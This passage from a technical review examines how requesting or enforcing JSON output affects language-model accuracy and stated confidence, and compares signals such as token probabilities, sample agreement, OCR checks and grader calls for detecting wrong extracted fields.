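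Something similar may explain Verma's 25-point loss for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that is only asked for JSON can work through the problem before writing the record, while a constrained model must start with an opening bracket. This is a guess, because Verma's chapter gives neither the schema nor the rule for extracting answers. Another of Verma's tests supports it by showing that constrained decoding does not hurt this model on every task. When the task was to choose a software function and fill in its arguments, the same model already wrote valid calls, and enforcing the schema left its accuracy unchanged at 55.5%.

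Results also vary a good deal around Lee and colleagues' average of 1.6 points. For JSON on maths problems alone, their figures for the six open models average a loss of 6.6 points from the request and a further 4.3 from the constraint, close to Verma's 4.4 for gpt-oss.

The two studies still found opposite effects from asking for JSON. It lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 9.1 points on Lee and colleagues' competition problems and raised it by 4.2 points on Verma's grade-school problems. Difficulty might explain the difference, since harder problems need more working, which a format can cut short, but neither study varied difficulty while keeping everything else the same.

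### Small models and simple tasks

In one of Ray's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a request for a meeting into a calendar entry, which takes almost no reasoning. All 200 replies fitted the schema whether or not the software enforced it, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. In 102 of the 104 faulty entries, the only error was the duration. One request for a 30-minute meeting produced an entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

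Blocked tokens alone can hardly explain this drop. If every unconstrained reply already fitted the schema, the model gave almost no probability to tokens that would break it, so removing them should have changed very little. Some other difference between the runs must have mattered. Constrained decoding software can enforce more than the schema does, such as a fixed field order or spacing, and a new order would change the text from which the model generates the duration. Ray does not identify the cause, but he found that one of his models, SmolLM2, had different accuracy under two decoding programs with the same schema. Developers should therefore test the software they will use.

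SmolLM2 was also an exception in the main test, because it was so poor at writing JSON unaided that enforcement raised its accuracy. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found the same for most of five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, tested on 14 tasks such as reading a receipt or a business card. With one constraint program, the average content score of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 77.1% to 98.6%, and no model's score fell. A typical error without the constraint was a price written as text ("4.98" in quotation marks) instead of as a number. Each task is worth about 7 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

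Both results are plausible for small models. Chavan's tasks mostly required copying or formatting, and the constraint corrects the most common mistake in such tasks. In Ray's main test, the enforced record had only an answer field, so the models had no space to work through a calculation. On two-step arithmetic, the share of correct answers, whatever their format, fell from 32.2% to 5.3%.

### Where to put the reasoning

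A developer can restore some of that room by adding a reasoning field, provided it comes before the answer. Reasoning that follows the answer can only defend it or contradict it. This invented record for 17 × 24 would pass any schema check:

```json
{
  "answer": 398,
  "reasoning": "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the total is 408."
}
```

With the fields the other way round, the model would have had "408" in front of it when it wrote the answer.

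Other fields can serve the same purpose. In an example schema from Singh and colleagues, the question is whether two film directors have the same nationality. The record lists each director and their nationality, then gives the verdict as true or false, and ends with a field called "reasoning". The list can help the model reach the right verdict, but the reasoning field can't, because the model writes it after the verdict.

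None of these studies swapped the two fields without changing anything else. The closest evidence comes from a smaller experiment by Ray, with 400 replies per format from four small models. Accuracy was 26.8% with an answer field alone, 36.5% with a rationale and an answer, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem first and software formatted the answer afterwards. The gain from adding a rationale is probably real, but the difference between the last two formats could be due to chance.

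A reasoning field is still not as good as free prose. The open models Lee and colleagues tested lost accuracy even though the sample schemas put the reasoning first. On grade-school maths, Nguyen and colleagues found that nine models did as well or up to 12 points better when they reasoned in prose and the constraint applied only to a short JSON answer at the end. This took a single call and fewer than 15 extra tokens. Lijin suggests that reasoning inside JSON is harder because the model has to escape every line break and quotation mark.

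But a required reasoning field can help a model that would otherwise answer without reasoning. On the logic puzzles, 16% of the prose replies from Olmo 3.1 32B were guesses with no reasoning, and the required field prevented this.

The order of the fields should matter less for models that think before they reply, but it still matters when companies switch thinking off, as many do to save time and money.

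### Invented values

Nguyen and colleagues' proof does not apply if the schema forbids the correct value. Suppose a form asks how many operations a patient has had, and the notes don't give a number. The model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.6, "1" 0.3 and "9" 0.1, but the schema allows only digits. Rescaling raises the probability of "1" to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, so the record will probably contain a "1" that nothing in the notes supports. A program that used the token probability as a measure of confidence would read 0.75 for a value that the model originally gave 0.3.

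Required text fields can have a similar problem. Chavan asked models to search the web and then send an email with the results. Under the constraint, Llama 3.2 1B produced both steps with every required field and received full marks, even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

In Lijin's best-known example, GPT-5.2 read a receipt for 0.46 units of bananas and returned a quantity of 1 through OpenAI's structured outputs, but 0.46 in free text. The schema allowed decimals, so the constraint did not block the right answer, and although the 1 looks like an invented value, it probably has a different cause. The free-text prompt also asked the model to explain its reasoning, and the structured one did not. The example is weak evidence against the constraint itself, because it is a single receipt and Lijin's company makes a tool that extracts records from free text.

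Singh and colleagues' Structured Output Benchmark gives a better idea of how common wrong values are in valid records. Across all three kinds of source, all 21 models returned valid JSON for more than 84% of records, but none got more than 80.4% of the values exactly right. For most models, the gap between these two rates was 15 to 25 percentage points. Some errors look like plausible readings of the source. For example, one meeting transcript gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35".

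The constraint was not the main cause of these errors. For most of the benchmark, the models saw the schema in the prompt and no software enforced it. Singh and colleagues then added enforcement for three models on the 115 meeting transcripts.

| | Valid records | Correct values | Correct values, valid records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, requested | 86.0% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, enforced | 95.6% | 27.0% | 28.2% |
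| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, requested | 77.3% | 19.0% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, enforced | 86.9% | 21.2% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4, requested | 86.9% | 18.0% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4, enforced | 80.8% | 17.3% | 21.4% |

The last column, which is not from the paper, divides the second column by the first. Invalid records score zero on values, so this gives a rough figure for the valid records alone. That figure barely changes for any of the three models. Enforcement changed how many records a program could read, but made almost no difference to the values inside them. The experiment did not include prose answers, so it can't show whether asking for JSON had already lowered accuracy.

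Developers can give the model an alternative to inventing a value by allowing "null" or adding a field for errors. Lijin doubts that this is enough, because the developer has to decide in advance what counts as an error, such as a receipt with no total, a single unreadable item or a photo of an elephant instead of a receipt. Lijin also warns that a prompt with a lot of text about errors may make the model report them too often, but gives no measurements. None of the studies in this section tested whether optional or null fields reduce invented values.

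The closest evidence comes from Verma's test of function calls, which includes requests that none of the available functions can handle, so the right response is to call nothing. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of these cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79.0% and Mistral-7B in only 46.0%, although Llama and Mistral were about equally accurate when a call was needed. Models may differ just as much in how often they use "null" when a schema allows it. A developer can measure this by deleting the sentence that supplies a field's value from each test document and counting how often the model still fills in the field.

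## Does the format change the confidence that a model states?

A developer who adds a confidence field has to choose its scale, its position in the record, whether the model reasons first, and whether the software enforces the schema. Any of these choices could change the stated number even if the answers stay the same. Researchers have tested the scale most directly. There is less evidence on position and almost none on enforcement.

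### Choosing the scale

Most confidence fields run from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether other ranges work better. They gave six models multiple-choice questions, grade-school maths problems and questions about common misconceptions. They prompted each model for an answer and then a whole number, with the lowest number meaning no confidence and the highest meaning absolute certainty. They changed only the two end numbers between runs.

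On the 0–100 scale, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68.4% of its replies and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and those answers were right 85% of the time. Stated confidence can cluster even more tightly in small models. Cacioli reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage.

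Dai and Wang then compared scales ending at 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Their main measure, meta-d′, comes from psychology and measures discrimination. It counts a confidence as high if it is above a cutoff, such as 90% of the scale, and compares how often right and wrong answers get high confidence:

meta-d′ = z(share of right answers with high confidence) − z(share of wrong answers with high confidence)

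Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If 84% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones have high confidence, meta-d′ is about 1 − 0 = 1. A value of 0 means that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

| | meta-d′, 0–5 | meta-d′, 0–20 | meta-d′, 0–100 | ECE, 0–20 | ECE, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
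| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.65 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.52 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The 0–20 scale did best for all six models and for a seventh that Dai and Wang added as a check. Its advantage for GPT-5.2 remained when they changed the prompt's wording or the randomness of the sampling.

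However, the cutoff makes the scales hard to compare. With a cutoff of 90%, "high confidence" means 91 to 100 on the 0–100 scale, 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, and only the top number on the 0–10 and 0–5 scales. A model that would state 95 out of 100 might choose 9 out of 10, which doesn't count as high. Some of the differences in meta-d′ may therefore come from where the cutoff falls.

How much the 0–20 scale improves calibration over the 0–100 scale depends heavily on how the answers are grouped by confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale when each group covered an equal range of confidence. When Dai and Wang used groups with equal numbers of answers, the errors were 0.051 and 0.048. For Llama 4 Maverick, the same change reduced the advantage of the 0–20 scale from 0.033 to 0.003.

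Unusual ranges gave worse results. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models kept their ratings near the top instead of spreading them over the new range, and GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell from 1.84 to 1.38. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave a number clearly outside the range in 21.2% of its replies. Even on that scale, 58% to 68% of ratings were multiples of five, depending on the model.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that the scale used to state confidence had almost no effect. They asked GPT-4o mini the 14,267 questions in PopQA, a test with many obscure facts, and had it state its confidence from 0 to 1, from 0 to 20, from 0 to 100 or as a percentage. ECE was 0.38 for the 0–1 format and 0.41 for the other three. The Brier score stayed between 0.34 and 0.36, and 62% or 63% of the answers were wrong in each format.

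The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why their results seem to conflict. Zong and colleagues tested one older model on open questions that it mostly got wrong, while Dai and Wang's models answered 68% to 81% of their questions correctly. Zong and colleagues also let the model say "I don't know" before giving its best guess, and asked for four decimal places in their 0–1 prompt. Most importantly, they compared the formats by calibration and Brier score but did not separately measure discrimination, where Dai and Wang claim the main benefit. The results therefore conflict less than they seem to, but Zong and colleagues' results don't support the idea that a 0–20 scale improves calibration.

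A third comparison also found little difference. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* compared a 0–9 scale with a 0–100 scale on four text-classification tasks. It measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), which is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a program sets aside more of the least confident ones. For Qwen3-32B, AUARC was 0.716 on the 0–9 scale and 0.713 on the 0–100 scale. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 0.773 on the 0–9 scale and 0.771 on the 0–100 scale.

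A 0–20 scale is therefore easy to try, but it probably won't help much. Dai and Wang's prompts always explained both ends of the scale, so their results may not apply to a schema that only requires a number.

### When the field takes only a few values

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model fills in 1,000 records and states a confidence of 95 for 600 of them, 90 for 250 and 80 for 150. The developer has time to check 100 records. If records below a threshold go to a person, a threshold of 85 sends 150 and a threshold of 80 sends none, and no threshold sends a number in between. Thresholds of 91 and 94 select the same records. A field that allows only "low", "medium" and "high" has this problem by design, because it allows only two thresholds.

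Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values when labelling 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative, which left few thresholds to choose from. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of answers left a remainder that was 97.9% accurate. A developer who needed 98% accuracy would have had to move to the next available threshold, which set aside 39.7%.

The paper's remedy uses information that the software normally throws away. When a model writes "95", it has assigned a probability to every digit it could have written in each position. Instead of taking the 95 at face value, the software calculates an average over the possible digits d, weighted by their probabilities:

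expected confidence = 10 × Σ d × p(tens digit is d) + Σ d × p(units digit is d)

Suppose the model writes 95 after giving the tens digit a probability of 0.7 of being 9, 0.2 of being 8 and 0.1 of being 7. The tens digit contributes 10 × (6.3 + 1.6 + 0.7) = 86 to the expected confidence. If the units digit has a probability of 0.8 of being 5, 0.1 of being 0 and 0.1 of being 8, it contributes 4.8, for a total of 90.8. Suppose the model also writes 95 for a second record, with the same probabilities for the units digit, but gives the tens digit a probability of 0.95 of being 9 and 0.05 of being 8. The expected confidence is then 94.3, so the program can rank the two records even though their stated confidence is the same.

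The calculation is approximate because the software only has the probabilities for the units digit after the 9 that the model wrote, and these might have been different after an 8. The formula also doesn't cover 100, and it needs adapting for models that encode "95" as a single token.

On the film reviews, this method produced 630 different values instead of eight, and the developer could reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the answers. The table shows averages for Qwen3-32B over all four classification tasks. Cost is relative to asking only for the label.

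| | AUROC | ECE | AUARC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Expected value of the digits | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| Average stated confidence over four replies | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
| Two guesses, each with a confidence | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.731 | 2.3 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0 |

The digit method had the best AUARC without extra compute, but it improved AUROC by only 0.009 and left calibration unchanged. It mostly lets the developer set finer thresholds. Asking for the two most likely labels, each with a confidence, improved AUROC and ECE more, although 93% of the ratings still fell on five values.

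Developers can use the digit method only if the provider returns token probabilities, and many commercial services don't. Averaging the stated confidence over several replies also breaks up the clusters. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this raised AUARC from 0.771 to 0.790 but cost about four times as much as a single rating.

### Before or after the answer

A confidence field that precedes the answer estimates a different quantity from one that follows it. *CALIBER* (2026) expresses this with two probabilities:

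confidence before = P(right | question)

confidence after = P(right | question, reasoning, answer)

A confidence stated before the answer estimates the chance that the model will solve the question, while one stated afterwards estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. Suppose a model solves a question in 60% of its attempts. A calibrated confidence before the answer is 0.60 every time. Afterwards, it might be 0.80 for the two thirds of attempts whose working looks sound and 0.20 for the rest. The average is still 0.60, but only the later numbers can separate good attempts from bad ones.

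The size of this advantage depends on how much the model can learn from its own answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence before and after answering in open and commercial models, with 1,800 samples per subject area. In nearly all settings, confidence stated afterwards was better calibrated and predicted correctness better. The improvements were generally modest, and were largest in mathematics, where a worked solution gives the model something to assess. Even then, confidence was still imperfectly calibrated, particularly in open models.

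Evidence from inside a model also suggests that its confidence forms late. Kumaran and colleagues, who found a confidence signal stored just after the answer in Gemma 3 27B, also examined the last token before the answer. A linear probe on the activations there explained about 20% of the variation in the confidence the model later stated, compared with about 75% just after the answer. Changing the activations before the answer had no effect on the stated confidence. But their prompt never asked for a confidence in advance, so this doesn't show what a model would do if a schema put the confidence field first.

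The confidence field should therefore come after the answer if it is used to decide whether to accept a record. Putting it before the answer is useful for other decisions, such as whether to send the question to a more expensive model before paying for an answer.

### Reasoning before the number

Letting a model reason before it fills in the confidence field mostly seems to help. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) required models to use up a fixed reasoning budget before stating an answer and a confidence, and it cites several earlier studies in which models that reasoned longer were better calibrated. But *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) cites work in which longer reasoning made models more overconfident, and in its own tests, reasoning first usually made forecasts worse.

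Researchers had models predict whether shoppers would do things like redeem a coupon. In one version, the model answered "yes" or "no" immediately, and software read the token probability of "yes". In another, the model wrote two to four sentences of reasoning before the software read that probability. The forecasts without reasoning ranked the shoppers better in 12 of 13 comparisons. Because the comparisons share models and shoppers, they are weaker evidence than 13 independent comparisons would be.

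The difference was largest in models that Kraisingkorn and colleagues had trained on shopping behaviour, where it reached 0.145 in AUROC. For the untrained Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning raised AUROC by 0.022 on one task and lowered it by 0.025 and 0.039 on two others. GPT-5.5 doesn't provide token probabilities, so it wrote a number either before or after its explanation. AUROC was 0.824 when the number came first and 0.810 when the explanation did. A developer using a general model can therefore expect a small effect, which could raise or lower AUROC.

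The written reasoning often left out the best evidence. For coupons, the strongest clue was how often a shopper had redeemed them before. In the model trained to explain its decisions, the rank correlation between this clue and the forecast fell from 0.72 without reasoning to 0.31 with it. Only 17% of the explanations mentioned the clue.

Kraisingkorn and colleagues also asked for a number from 0 to 100 before any verdict, which is closest to a confidence field. These are the results for one of the trained models on the coupon task, where 19.9% of shoppers actually redeemed the coupon:

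| | AUROC | Brier score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "yes", no reasoning | 0.697 | 0.469 | 75.9% |
| Token probability of "yes", after reasoning | 0.682 | 0.219 | 21.3% |
| Number written before the verdict | 0.689 | 0.149 | 22.2% |

A forecast of 19.9% for every shopper would have had a Brier score of 0.159, so only the written number did better, and only slightly. In another model, whose token probabilities were already well calibrated, the written number lowered AUROC by 0.046 and did not improve calibration.

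These were forecasts about other people, so the results may not apply to a model's confidence in its own answers. But they suggest an exception to the advice to put reasoning first. A model needs the reasoning to reach the answer to a calculation, but when a judgement depends on many weak clues, a short explanation may leave some of them out, and it can be better to ask for the verdict and number before the explanation. Neither this study nor the one on mathematics shows which order suits copying values out of a document.

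### Asking in a second call

A developer can also ask for the confidence after the model has finished its reply. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) does this with the follow-up question "How confident are you in your previous answer?" and a request for a score from 0 to 100. The request can't affect the answer, because the model has already written it. In a single call, a confidence field could affect the answer even if it comes last, because the model usually receives a description of the whole record before it starts writing.

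A model seems to state about the same confidence in its answer whether it has just generated the answer or is given it in the prompt. When Kim and Kang inserted a model's own answer into the original prompt and had it write only the probability, its stated confidence changed by at most 0.022 across 20 combinations of model and dataset. Whose answer it appears to be may matter more. Kim and Kang cite a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that chat models state lower confidence in an answer when the prompt presents it as the user's instead of their own. A follow-up call that leaves the answer in the model's own reply could therefore produce a higher number than one that pastes it into a new question.

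A second call uses more compute, since the model has to process the question and any documents again. None of these studies compared the two arrangements with everything else fixed, so it is unclear whether a second call improves calibration enough to justify the extra compute.

### Enforcing the schema

No published study appears to have kept the questions fixed, changed only the schema or the constrained decoding, and measured the calibration of stated confidence. Researchers have studied accuracy under required formats far more than calibration. The experiments by Lee, Nguyen, Verma, Ray and their colleagues measured whether answers were correct and records were valid. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) compares six constrained-decoding programs by which schema features they support, how often the output complies with the schema, and how well models do on other tasks under the constraint.

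*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. It compares methods of getting a class label and a confidence from a model, some of which enforce JSON. The methods that enforce JSON were less accurate on average than the best method, although some of the most accurate combinations of model and method used enforced JSON. The highest average AUROC came from a method that constrains the model to a JSON record with a single-token answer. But this method takes its confidence from token probabilities, so the result doesn't show how enforcing JSON affects a confidence that the model states.

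Constrained decoding should hardly change the stated confidence if the schema allows any number from 0 to 1 and the model was going to write one anyway, because the constraint removes very little probability. A short list of permitted values is more likely to change it. Suppose the schema allows only 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, and the model would otherwise write 0.95. It starts with "0.", and the software then blocks the 9. If the model's probabilities for the next digit were 0.90 for 9, 0.06 for 7, 0.03 for 5 and 0.01 for 2, rescaling raises the last three to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The record will then most likely state 0.75, although 1.00 is closer to 0.95.

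Enforcing the format could also make the answers worse without lowering the stated confidence. In Ray's calendar test, enforcement lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%. If the records had included a confidence of 0.95 both with and without enforcement, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have grown from 3.5 points to 47.

A developer can test whether enforcing JSON changes the stated confidence by running the same graded questions with JSON requested and with JSON enforced, then comparing accuracy, average confidence and AUROC. If the confidence differs, the answers may have changed too. To separate the effect on confidence from the effect on the answers, the developer can insert the same finished answers in both formats and have the model fill in only the confidence field. Kim and Kang used this method with a single format.

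## What predicts a wrong field better than the model's own confidence?

A developer can judge a field without relying on the model's stated confidence. They can look at the token probabilities of the extracted value, or draw several samples and count how many agree (self-consistency). They can also have a model grade the record in a separate call, or have a model read the document in two ways and compare the results. If the source is a scan, they can use text-recognition software to check the value against the page.

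| Signal | Model calls in the tests below | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | None |
| Token probability of the value | 1 | A provider that returns token probabilities |
| Self-consistency | 5 | Answers that software can compare |
| Grading in a separate call | 2 to 6, or one extra per field | A model that is good at spotting errors |
| Two different readings | 2 | A second prompt with different weaknesses |
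| Signals from the document | 1, plus text recognition | A scanned or photographed page |

Token probabilities require almost no extra computation if the provider returns them. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) could not get them from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and they note that Anthropic doesn't offer them. According to *VERDI* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini returns no token probabilities and developers can't set its sampling randomness, which ruled out self-consistency in that study.

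### A comparison on invoices

In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested most of these signals on the same data. GPT-4o extracted values such as tax numbers, addresses and dates from real invoices, and 26.6% of the values were wrong. Kumar used 1,072 extracted fields to train classifiers that predict whether a value is right, and kept 267 for testing.

GPT-4o read each invoice with two different prompts. The first required a value for a named field, so the model tended to make one up if the invoice didn't contain one. The second required a list of the values that stood out on the page, and the model tended to miss inconspicuous ones. A value that appears only in the first reading is therefore suspect. Repeating the first prompt five times is less likely to expose an invented value than comparing the two readings, because the model has to fill the field every time.

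Optical character recognition (OCR) software also read each page and gave the position of each word and a confidence in it, so Kumar could check whether the extracted value matched text on the page. The table gives the AUROC of each signal, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Signal | AUROC | Trained on labelled fields |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | No |
| Average token probability | 0.705 | No |
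| Agreement of five samples | 0.744 | No |
| Agreement between the two readings | 0.828 | Yes |
| Several token-probability measures | 0.880 | Yes |
| Text-recognition signals | 0.896 | Yes |
| All signals combined | 0.928 | Yes |

Kumar concludes that the document predicts errors better than the model's own uncertainty does. Suppose a smudge makes the 8 in "8,450.00" look like a 3. The model reads a 3, which is the most likely digit given the image. The token probability for the 3 will be high, repeated samples will mostly agree, and the stated confidence will probably be high too, because all three signals depend on the same misreading. Text-recognition software may give the smudged character a low score or read it as an 8.

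The two most useful measures in Kumar's classifier track how closely the extracted value matches what the text-recognition software found in the same place. They at least partly show whether a different program agrees with the model, not only how legible the page is. Checking agreement or legibility doesn't help much if the model copies a clear date from the wrong line, an error that Goh and Mueller often saw.

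The size of the gain is less certain than it looks in the table. Token probabilities scored 0.705 as a simple average and 0.880 when a trained classifier combined several measures of them. Much of the improvement over the first three rows therefore comes from training on labelled fields. The fairer comparison for text recognition is 0.896 against 0.880, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The test set has only about 71 wrong fields, which by a standard approximation gives an AUROC near 0.9 a margin of error of about 0.04 either way.

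One of Kumar's headline results, 99.1% accuracy after setting aside the least confident 20% of fields, is also impossible as stated. Only 73.4% of fields were right overall, so even a perfect ranking would give about 92% accuracy on the remaining 80% (73.4 ÷ 80). Kumar works for Perfios, a document-processing company, and tested only one extraction model.

### Moving to a new type of document

A trained classifier may stop working on documents unlike those it was trained on. Kumar's was trained only on invoices but still did fairly well on shop receipts, with an AUROC of 0.858. A larger study found a much steeper drop in performance.

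*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Quantiphi, tested 15,291 fields that Gemini 3 Flash had extracted. The researchers gave a small open model the page and the extracted values, and had it mark where each value appears. A classifier then used the small model's activations to predict whether each value was right, with an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.730 when it used the small model's token probabilities. So even if a commercial model returns only text, a developer can run an open model beside it and use the open model's activations to check the fields.

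Adding a text-recognition check to the token probabilities raised AUROC only from 0.730 to 0.773. The check covered the region that the small model had marked, which was wrong for 58% of the fields. Harikrishnan and colleagues then trained the model to find the right region, and it did so for 85% of the fields. With the trained model, the same check raised AUROC from 0.793 to 0.906.

But on a set of shareholder notices that the classifier had not seen in training, the AUROC of the activation signal fell from 0.914 to 0.543, which is close to chance. On registration forms it was 0.795. Labelling about 120 fields from the new documents restored much of the ability to predict whether the marked region was right. AUROC for the region rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on one set and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other. This doesn't show that 120 labels would also restore the ability to predict whether the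 value was right.

### Asking the same question again

Self-consistency needs no training data. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) compared it with other signals, using five models that answered questions about tables and stated their confidence in JSON. On 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, their stated confidence was often useless. GPT-4o averaged 99.5% confidence but 76.2% accuracy, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.522.

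Voss also tested a variation on self-consistency that changes the input instead of drawing random samples. Software writes the same table in four formats (Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV) and asks the question once with each:

confidence = answers that match the most common answer ÷ number of formats

If the model answers "37" for three formats and "41" for the fourth, the confidence is 0.75. The four versions contain the same information, so a change in the answer suggests that the model is reacting to the notation. Accuracy was above 85% when all four answers agreed and below 40% when fewer than three did.

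On TableBench, a harder set of 836 questions, both kinds of agreement ranked answers better than the model's own judgement. The second column shows results for when the model answered the question and then, in a separate turn, labelled its answer as correct or incorrect.

| AUROC on TableBench | Stated confidence | "Is your answer correct?" | Four formats | Five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.697 | 0.624 | 0.776 | 0.854 |
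| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.756 | 0.423 | 0.794 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.747 | 0.699 | 0.776 | 0.828 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.852 | Not tested |

Voss claims that changing the format matches ordinary sampling with 20% fewer calls (four instead of five). This held for Llama on the Wikipedia tables, where AUROC was 0.737 for formats and 0.752 for samples. On TableBench, however, five samples did better for all three models that Voss tested with both methods, and for Llama the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. The two methods also catch partly different errors. Combining them on the Wikipedia tables raised Llama's AUROC to 0.819, using nine calls per question.

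Agreement across formats doesn't always predict wrong fields better than stated confidence does. On the Wikipedia tables, Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.776 for agreement. None of the five models is recent, and stated confidence is more informative in some newer ones, so agreement's advantage may now be smaller.

Five samples also give a program few thresholds to choose from, because the share of them that agree can take only five or six values. Drawing more samples would fix this, but each one requires another call.

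The more serious weakness is that a model can repeat the same mistake across samples. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples for each run of a question. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate, but its samples agreed less often. Fifty-three people had run the tests with their own prompts, but when Ding repeated a small part with one fixed prompt, GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more often without being more accurate. These questions are much harder than most data extraction, so samples should agree on a wrong answer less often when a model extracts data from invoices.

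Disagreement between samples can't reveal an error that every sample repeats. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues that used 15 samples per question. A measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46 when all 15 samples gave the same wrong answer. Asking a model from another company may not fully solve this. In a small exploratory test, Ding found that two Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would explain.

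### A separate call that grades the fields

In Voss's test, asking a model whether its own answer was correct mostly did worse than the confidence it had stated in the first place. Goh and Mueller's CONSTRUCT gives the checking model more specific tasks. It makes five calls to a cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, each with the original request, the schema and the finished record:

- One call argues why the record might be wrong and then scores the whole record.
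- Two calls score every field, one with a number from 0 to 100 and the other with a phrase from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect".
- Two calls list the suspect fields and then score the whole record. A listed field gets 0.1 and an unlisted one 0.9.

A field's final score is the average of its four field scores. To score the whole record, CONSTRUCT takes the harmonic mean of the field scores from each of the two field-scoring calls. It then averages the two results with the three scores for the whole record. The harmonic mean is the number of fields divided by the sum of 1/score. If four fields score 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98, their ordinary average is 0.54, but their harmonic mean is only 0.10. The lower number suits a record score because one wrong field makes the whole record wrong. Records with many fields often contain an error. In a test with 56 types of personal data, GPT-5 got 97.9%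 of the fields right, but only 46% of its records had no errors.

In one example, the model extracted "us" as a location from a text about an investor who could sell "its stake in us". CONSTRUCT scored this value at 0.19 and the fields the model had correctly left empty at 0.95.

Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on records from five models across four datasets, and it had the highest AUROC in every comparison. Grading each field in its own call was more accurate than grading all fields in one call. But a record with 50 fields needs 50 extra calls, and one company ran into its provider's usage limits. CONSTRUCT always makes five extra calls, which can run at the same time. Removing any one call lowered AUROC by 3.2% to 5.7%, and adding others improved it by less than 1%.

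The authors work for Cleanlab, which sells this kind of scoring. *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* (Goh and Mueller, 2025), a company post, presents the same results as a reason to use its product. The authors prepared the four datasets themselves because they found many mistakes in the answer keys of existing ones. The competing graders used a general-purpose prompt that asked about helpfulness, depth and creativity, which matter little when checking a field such as an invoice number. A prompt that asked only about errors might have narrowed the gap. The comparison left out self-consistency and text recognition.

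Ordinary code can catch some errors without a model. In Cleanlab's main example, an invoice for $1,530.00 dated 12 February 2024 becomes a record with the amount 1530.50 and the date 2024-02-31. Code can detect that 31 February doesn't exist and that 1530.50 appears nowhere in the text. A developer should run such checks before paying for five model calls.

### Recalibration on labelled data

A developer with a set of labelled fields can also correct the confidence numbers themselves. This is called recalibration. One common method, Platt scaling, passes each confidence c through an S-shaped curve:

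corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × c + b))

Software chooses a and b so that the corrected numbers best fit the labelled outcomes. Isotonic regression instead sorts the fields by confidence and fits a step function that never decreases. The height of each step is the accuracy of the fields in it.

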